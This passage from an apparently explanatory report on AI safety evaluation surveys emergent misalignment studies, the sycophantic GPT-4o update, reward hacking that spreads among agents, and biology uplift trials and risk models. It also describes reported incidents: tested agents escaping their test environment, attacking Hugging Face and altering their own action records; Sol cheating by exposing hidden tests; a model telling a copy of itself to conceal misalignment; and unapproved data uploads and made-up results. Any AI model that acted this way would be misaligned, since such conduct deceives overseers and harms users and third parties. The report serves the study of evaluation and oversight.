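It is less clear whether broad misalignment could arise by accident. Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about villains and domination. This did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and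 answers based on the same pages did.

One of the two main explanations is that models learn from their original training to imitate many kinds of character, and bad examples make a harmful character more active. Wang and colleagues found a component of GPT-4o's internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Sometimes the researchers could tell from this component that a training method was causing misalignment before they could see it in sampled answers. This is promising for testers because it doesn't depend on asking the right question. A few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment.

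Nadaf found a similar structure in the open model Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training examples, so the blocking may have interfered with learning more generally. Nadaf's results for the security-course control differ from the original ones. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the course version.

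Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and that talk of an evil character is misleading. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data. Prompts closer to that data led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The same content also caused about half as much misalignment when it was written as code instead of advice. The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harm, because it was calculated from averages over groups of prompts and from whichever layer of the model predicted best.

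The explanations lead to different tests. If Li and colleagues are right, a developer can work out before fine-tuning which questions are most at risk, and ask those. If the persona account is right, monitoring a few internal components is better. A developer could do both, and neither would take long compared with the fine-tuning.

### The update that flattered its users

The experiments on emergent misalignment used data that researchers had made bad on purpose, but in April 2025 updates meant to improve ChatGPT made a new version of GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through testing.

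Before release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, though some covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version. No test used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

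Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI gave its favourable numbers more weight than these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Even a larger user trial would have been a poor check on sycophancy, because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training as a reward. OpenAI thinks this reward helped to weaken the one that had been limiting sycophancy. People often enjoy agreement, so a model that learned to please them in training would also tend to do well in the trial.

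OpenAI also suspects that the changes caused the damage in combination, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. Testing every combination is difficult for any developer, since ten changes have 45 possible pairs and more than 1,000 possible combinations, but the developer can test the one combination it plans to release.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Two days of use revealed the behaviour because it was common and visible, and OpenAI could reverse it. Waiting for problems to appear in use would be a much worse way to discover behaviour that was rare or hidden, or that did lasting damage the first time it occurred.

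### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in groups and build on each other's output, but most tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much working with other agents changes an agent's behaviour. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

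Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Its instructions were not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing a program that recognised the test's input and returned the answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code and, usually, see whether the system had accepted it.

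| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem alone, with a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A record containing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The rise from 7% to 94% is large, and a developer that tested only lone agents would have had no warning of it. Part of the rise doesn't depend on other agents, though. One sentence about how acceptance worked made 44% of lone agents cheat, and an ordinary single-agent test could have included that sentence.

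Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record also cheated. They had seen a method that worked, however the cheat was labelled. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

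Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments that changed only a label, because most agents acquired cheating neighbours as the network ran instead of by random assignment. Seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat.

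The habit did not always last. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost vanished, and in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem. These experiments therefore fall well short of establishing that the habit would persist through months of accumulated notes like Heron's.

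Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results don't establish a fixed difference between developers. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The results show that a group can behave very differently from its members, but not how often a first cheat appears in real work.

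### An attack that began during a test

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on difficult security problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

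Tests of single agents had not shown how such a group would develop. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that agents justified continuing partly on the grounds that their peers were already taking part, and finds almost no tests of groups in developers' published safety reports. It is uncertain how much the agents influenced each other, because they would probably have discovered the channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off some monitoring and used models that refused fewer security requests, so the incident doesn't directly show how its released products behave.

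Testing a capable agent means using it, so harm can start during the test. A decision about whether to release the agent then comes too late to prevent that harm.

### What incident reports cannot supply

An incident proves that something can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many comparable tests were run. One breach would suggest a rate of one in 1,000 if OpenAI had run 1,000 such tests, but one in 100,000 if it had run 100,000. It also isn't obvious what to count, since the attack could be treated as one event, 700 agents' separate decisions, or one bad week in a long research programme. Even with a known denominator, a single event gives only a rough estimate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed rate to nearly six times that rate.

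Reports also leave out events that nobody noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. The activity leading up to the attack had begun in May, according to Forlini, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. A smaller intrusion, or one against a less watchful victim, might never have been publicly reported.

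A standard method that ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many incidents went unseen. Suppose two teams search the same logs independently. One finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so its 15 are probably about half of the total. That makes 30 incidents, of which both teams missed five. But the method assumes that an incident missed by one team is no more likely to be missed by the other. Some of the agents in the July attack altered the records of their own actions. Both teams would have trouble finding incidents hidden this way, so the estimate would be too low.

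The historical record provides very little evidence about the probability of events that have never occurred. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were the same every year, three years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above 63%, and ten years would rule out only those above 26%. These limits are high because the record is short, and they are no reason to think the true risk is close to them. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, although the models, their users and their access to other systems change from year to year.

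Lesser incidents are more common, so researchers could measure how often they happen more reliably if developers also reported how much their agents were used and how well those agents were monitored. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from that data, researchers would still have to estimate what fraction of lesser incidents would turn into one. They can't measure that fraction because no catastrophe has occurred yet.

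## From test scores to the probability of a catastrophe

Suppose testers correctly find that Heron breaks into a typical industrial control system in 30% of attempts. They still can't say how likely a catastrophe is. That depends on how many people would want to make such an attack and could get hold of the agent, and on what else they would need, such as a way into the operator's network. It also depends on whether the operator would notice the intruder in time, and on how much harm would follow if not. Two countries could face very different risks from the same agent if only one of them keeps its water and power systems off the internet.

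### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the page is not part of the model's input. To guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, developers would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

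They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners, must lie outside the model. The exceptions include content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also want developers to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. They still think red teaming is useful as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Traditional safety engineers take a similar view of other machines. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that these engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

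Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Testers can also reply that a model that can't help with a dangerous task at all can't help in any setting, so good evidence of inability would rule out the risk without any knowledge of users or defences. METR (2026) notes that developers could until recently use biology benchmarks to help rule out risk, because models did worse than experts. Models began to do better than experts in early 2025, and a high score can't show that a model is dangerous, because an able model is dangerous only if the other conditions for harm are also met.

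Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. The argument seems weakest for an agent that does harm unprompted. Heron's tendency to copy confidential files comes from the model, although its owner's permissions determine which files it can reach.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark is valid if its scores reflect what it is meant to measure. Psychologists have long had to check the validity of their own tests. For example, a questionnaire on extraversion is of little use unless people who score high on it also behave in a more extraverted way.

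Many AI benchmarks have not had an equivalent check. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored answers. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, found that across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability and training computation, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Newer tests may have a similar problem, since Sheahan and Carroll could not tell whether everyday faults largely determined models' overall scores on Petri.

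The format of a test can also change the result. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to a widely used benchmark of biology research, requires models to write their answers and to find information or work from files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model. The original probably overstated how well models would do in more realistic work, although the newer version is still a test on a computer.

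Questionnaires about values and behaviour are harder to draw conclusions from. In one benchmark, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers poorly predict what an agent built on the same model would do.

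In the questionnaire, the model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. A real agent in the same situation would get a stream of lunch plans, company policies and file names, with the replacement mentioned in passing in an email. It would have to notice the email, work out what it meant and think of copying itself, and it could then act over many steps instead of picking an option. The questionnaire also relies on the model being able to predict its own behaviour and reporting it honestly.

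Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and say it is still an open empirical question whether the answers carry over to agents. Their argument counts most against reassuring results. If a model chooses to endanger the child, its developer has reason to investigate, but the right answer is so obvious that giving it is almost no evidence of safety.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

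Uplift trials directly test part of the step from test score to harm by giving some people a model and others only the internet. Three recent trials of people with little training in biology had very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) gave novices problems from eight benchmarks to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), an Amazon study, had non-experts write attack plans, which experts rated without knowing who had used a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks to work without guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The main measure was how many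 completed all three core tasks.

| Study | Participants | Internet only | With AI models | Effect of the models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, problems on a computer | 57 | about 5% correct | about 17% correct | odds 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, written plans, biology only | 139 | expert ratings | expert ratings | no material improvement |
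| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded | success 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |

The computer study and the laboratory trial used models of about the same generation, including OpenAI's o3. METR reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet access to o3 and competing models produced no measurable rise in the number of novices who finished the laboratory work. The benchmark score was therefore a poor guide to whether a novice with o3 could work like an expert.

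The computer study has some weaknesses. Ten of its participants alternated between the two conditions instead of being assigned at random, and a few found some of the benchmark questions online. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than novices did with help from the models, which suggests that the novices were not using them well.

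Gupta and colleagues tested 527 people across biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Experts rated the model's guidance as equal to an expert's in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but only the radiological plans improved materially over plans made with the internet alone, so good instructions didn't always produce better plans. To count as material, the gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. This strict rule helps prevent false alarms but could miss a model that helps with only one of these tasks. After Amazon added protections, the results of a repeat test no longer exceeded the company's limits. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are also predictions.

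### What the laboratory result leaves open

The interval from the laboratory trial is wide because only nine people succeeded. If 66 out of 1,000 people would succeed with the internet alone, which was the rate in the trial, the interval allows for anything from 16 to 173 successes with a model. Models could therefore reduce the number of people who succeed, or increase it by more than 100.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The rates they found were much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If someone had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and then learned only that the result was not significant, they should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%.

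Other results from the trial weakly suggest that the models helped. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the steps are not independent, since anyone who fails an early step can't reach the next. Still, the pooled estimate makes a very large benefit unlikely for those models and those novices.

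Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Forty per cent of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many readers took the result as evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was still a strong barrier.

A later study of the records weakens that reading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one core task, 56 people in the model group appeared to have completed a planning stage done entirely on a computer, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Measured against those 29, the success rate is 41%, so the hands-on part may have been about half as great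 an obstacle as it had seemed. However, people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, which would make 41% too high for the rest.

The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence in any case.

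The trial may overstate the danger from a real attacker, because it simplified some tasks and supplied materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain. It may also understate the danger, because participants could work only during four-hour sessions and an attacker might spend longer learning to use the models. METR, whose account comes from a researcher who helped to run the trial, says nobody yet knows in which direction such trials err. It also warns that trials with teams of experts, which matter more for new kinds of weapon, will be much harder to run.

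### Results about last year's models

METR counted four new leading models released during the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants some of them as they came out, but published their results six months after the work ended.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured this delay in 5,775 medical papers that named a model. The median time from a model's release to the paper's publication was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for papers posted without peer review. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updated. The 22 that tested a current family were no further behind than other kinds of study, so slow research was not the main reason for the trials' longer delay. Although 22 trials is a small sample, the result suggests that researchers can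 shorten the delay a good deal by choosing newer models.

METR proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether scores on the quick benchmarks that developers use for each release still mean what they seem to mean. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than it cost to build one of the main biology benchmarks. METR adds that the plan works only where a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, so a trial showing that a downloadable model is dangerous would come too late.

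### Multiplying the factors

Even a perfect trial would supply only one of the quantities needed for a risk estimate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) observes that no cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model carrying out a ransomware attack by itself. Quantitative risk models try to make that link. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build one:

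1. Describe an attack in terms of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the tactics they need and the chance that each works, and the damage from a success.
2. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
3. Choose measurements, such as benchmark scores, that might indicate how much AI would change them.
4. Ask experts how much each quantity would change at a given score, and how sure they are.
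5. Draw a value for each quantity at random from the experts' ranges, combine the values into a total, and repeat many times to get a range of totals.

The companion work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this to cyberattacks. It takes its tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and ties its estimates to two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. It also uses language models as estimators and compares their totals with those from human experts. Using models makes estimates much cheaper, but agreement between the two totals would not show that either was right.

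In an invented example, 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these numbers to 150 attackers, three attempts each, 8% and $1.2 million, the expected damage is $43.2 million. Because the factors multiply, the total more than quadruples even though no single factor rises by more than 60%. A test that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

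Multiplying uncertain estimates also compounds their uncertainty. Suppose analysts expect one serious attempt a year to make a biological weapon, a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attempt produces a working weapon, and a 1 in 100 chance that a working weapon causes mass casualties. The central estimate is one catastrophe every 100,000 years. If each of the three numbers could be ten times too high or too low, at 95% confidence, the uncertainty in the combined estimate is wider still.

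Counted in powers of ten, each factor is uncertain by 1. If the errors are independent, some will tend to cancel, and the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73, and 10^1.73 ≈ 54.

If the errors all go the same way, they simply add up to 3, and 10³ is 1,000.

| How the three errors are related | Lowest estimate, per year | Highest estimate, per year |
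|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 5.4 million | 1 in 1,850 |
| All in the same direction | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

The average risk also matters because expected harm depends on it, not on the central estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve in powers of ten, the average risk is about eight times the central estimate when the errors are independent, and several hundred times when they move together.

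Errors in the different factors are probably at least partly related. An expert who overrates the difficulty of hands-on work will probably underestimate the chance of producing a weapon, and may also underestimate how many people will try. A simulation that draws each factor separately would therefore produce a range that is too narrow. Tests can reduce the uncertainty in the factor they measure, but even if the middle factor in this example were known exactly, the other two would leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of 26 to 100 in either direction.

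### Asking experts

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data* accepts that early risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement, and cites the US nuclear regulator's successful use of it. But nuclear engineers also have decades of records of how pumps and valves fail, while experts on AI catastrophes have no comparable record.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. To give this second estimate, the experts had to judge for themselves how much a test score would change what people could do in a laboratory.

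They may not be good at this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were published. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of the share completing all core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
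| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them are uncertain. The trial was imprecise, so the forecasts of the models' effect may have been less wrong than they look. That imprecision is a weaker explanation for the errors in the forecasts for people without models. Those errors matter because every estimate of added risk starts from such a baseline.

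The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The definition included laboratory accidents, so their estimates are not of the risk from AI alone. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Even among the 15 respondents who forecast the trial most accurately, the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

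Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed respondents the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. For a hypothetical future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%. The answers were also closer together than before. The evidence may have settled some disagreements, or respondents may have moved towards the group's view after seeing it, as people often do. The survey can't separate the two effects.

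Events are unlikely to show which estimate was right. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, someone who put the risk at 0.005% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.995%, and someone who put it at 1% will have given it 99%. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without an outbreak to rule out an annual risk of 1% with 95% confidence.

Risk models and surveys are more useful for comparing options. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a safeguard is worth its cost. If the number of attackers is the same with and without the safeguard, an error in that number cancels out of the ratio of the two risks. The developer can then reasonably conclude that the safeguard would halve a risk without knowing whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million, but it can't tell from this whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

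## What outside evaluators could and could not conclude

Nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI model, so a developer that calls the risk low is relying partly on its own judgement. Some developers ask outsiders to check that judgement. METR, an independent evaluation group, published several such checks in 2026. It was unusually open about what it could measure and how much control the developers had over its reports.

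### One test, three answers

METR is best known for a measure called the 50% time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers defined this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. They time experts on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. (AISI's time horizons use a stricter 80%.)

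In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that each take a person between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests used for grading. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

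| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates are so far apart because results on the longest tasks strongly affect where the curve crosses 50%. In an invented example, a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with eight honest successes, eight cheats and four failures. If the tester counts the cheats as failures, the success rate on the long tasks is 40% and the curve crosses 50% at about 10 hours. Discarding the cheats raises the rate to 8/12, or 67%, and moves the crossing to about 57 hours. Counting them as successes raises the rate to 80% and moves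 the crossing to about 1,800 hours, more than 100 times the length of any task in the test.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it avoided. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If METR caught most of the cheating, the lowest figure is a rough lower bound, because it rests on honest successes, but the test gave no usable upper bound.

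METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusions are plausible, but the scores came from the company under evaluation, and a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump. For example, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had recently exceeded AISI's trend for hacking by a wide margin.

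### Misbehaviour that testers can see

Sol also misbehaved outside METR's tests. Transformer, citing the system card, reports that in simulated coding work based on real tasks from OpenAI's staff, about one task in 400 included an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. These actions included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

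METR found this partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and told METR about it. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use extensively and not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

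The inference is weaker than it sounds, because clumsy misbehaviour is the easiest kind to catch. OpenAI reported a more informative incident, in which it found that the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's monitoring can therefore catch some attempts at concealment, but nobody knows how many others succeeded.

METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether Astra behaves better or hides more. Apollo Research also found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, but OpenAI's system card cautions that a model might recognise a test without saying so. METR says that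 a traditional evaluation before release can't resolve these uncertainties, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Tests that the best models pass

Even when models don't cheat, a test stops distinguishing between the best of them once they pass nearly all of it, and evaluators then call the test saturated. *Overview*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A stronger and more dangerous successor could not score higher. A companion page, *Section 2*, adds that the model saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests, so the company made judgement calls in concluding that catastrophic risks remained low.

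Some newer hacking tests still show differences in ability between models. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests in its system card, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But harder tests are expensive to build. The head of one testing company told Axios that building a benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws would require buying information about them. That can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

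Anthropic has relied increasingly on judgement in biology. In June it described its decision about whether Mythos 5 had crossed a biology threshold as "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. For AI research, it also surveyed its own staff about Mythos Preview. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, according to the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. If the 18 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who agreed would be about 0.1% to 27%. Staff know the work far better than a benchmark's designers do, but their answers are opinions about what a model can do rather than measurements of it.

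METR had criticised an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

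METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. This was good evidence, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

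Anthropic revised another judgement in September, raising its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Testers who get only a short time with a model, and can only query it, can try fewer tests and can conclude less from finding no problems. Axios reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and often share one capped connection with other testers. Larger token budgets reveal more of a model's ability, so such a cap limits what testers can find.

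Three evaluations that METR carried out between June and October 2026 show how much the terms can differ.

| Subject of the evaluation | What METR could use | The developer's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Queries to two versions of the model, its raw written reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Review and approval |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Queries to the model, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher | Review and editing |
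| The pace of research at Anthropic | Internal test scores, training data such as computation used, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information |

METR (2026) concluded in September that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance on a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. When it published these observations in November, it referred readers to its newer assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

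*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With access to the model's internal numbers, they can mount stronger attacks, fine-tune the model and study its internal activity. With information about how the developer trained and deployed the model, they can examine that process and design tests for the model's likely weaknesses. In the sandbagging games, the auditors identified Cedar only after they could fine-tune it, which supports the paper's point about fine-tuning.

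Developers object that wider access creates security risks. Anyone who steals a model's internal numbers can run it without the developer's safeguards, and details of its training could help competitors. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't justify limiting auditors to queries. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal protections, such as having auditors work at the developer's premises. They also recommend that auditors publish what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results.

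Legal review restricts what an evaluator can tell the public. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the report. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and the review did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

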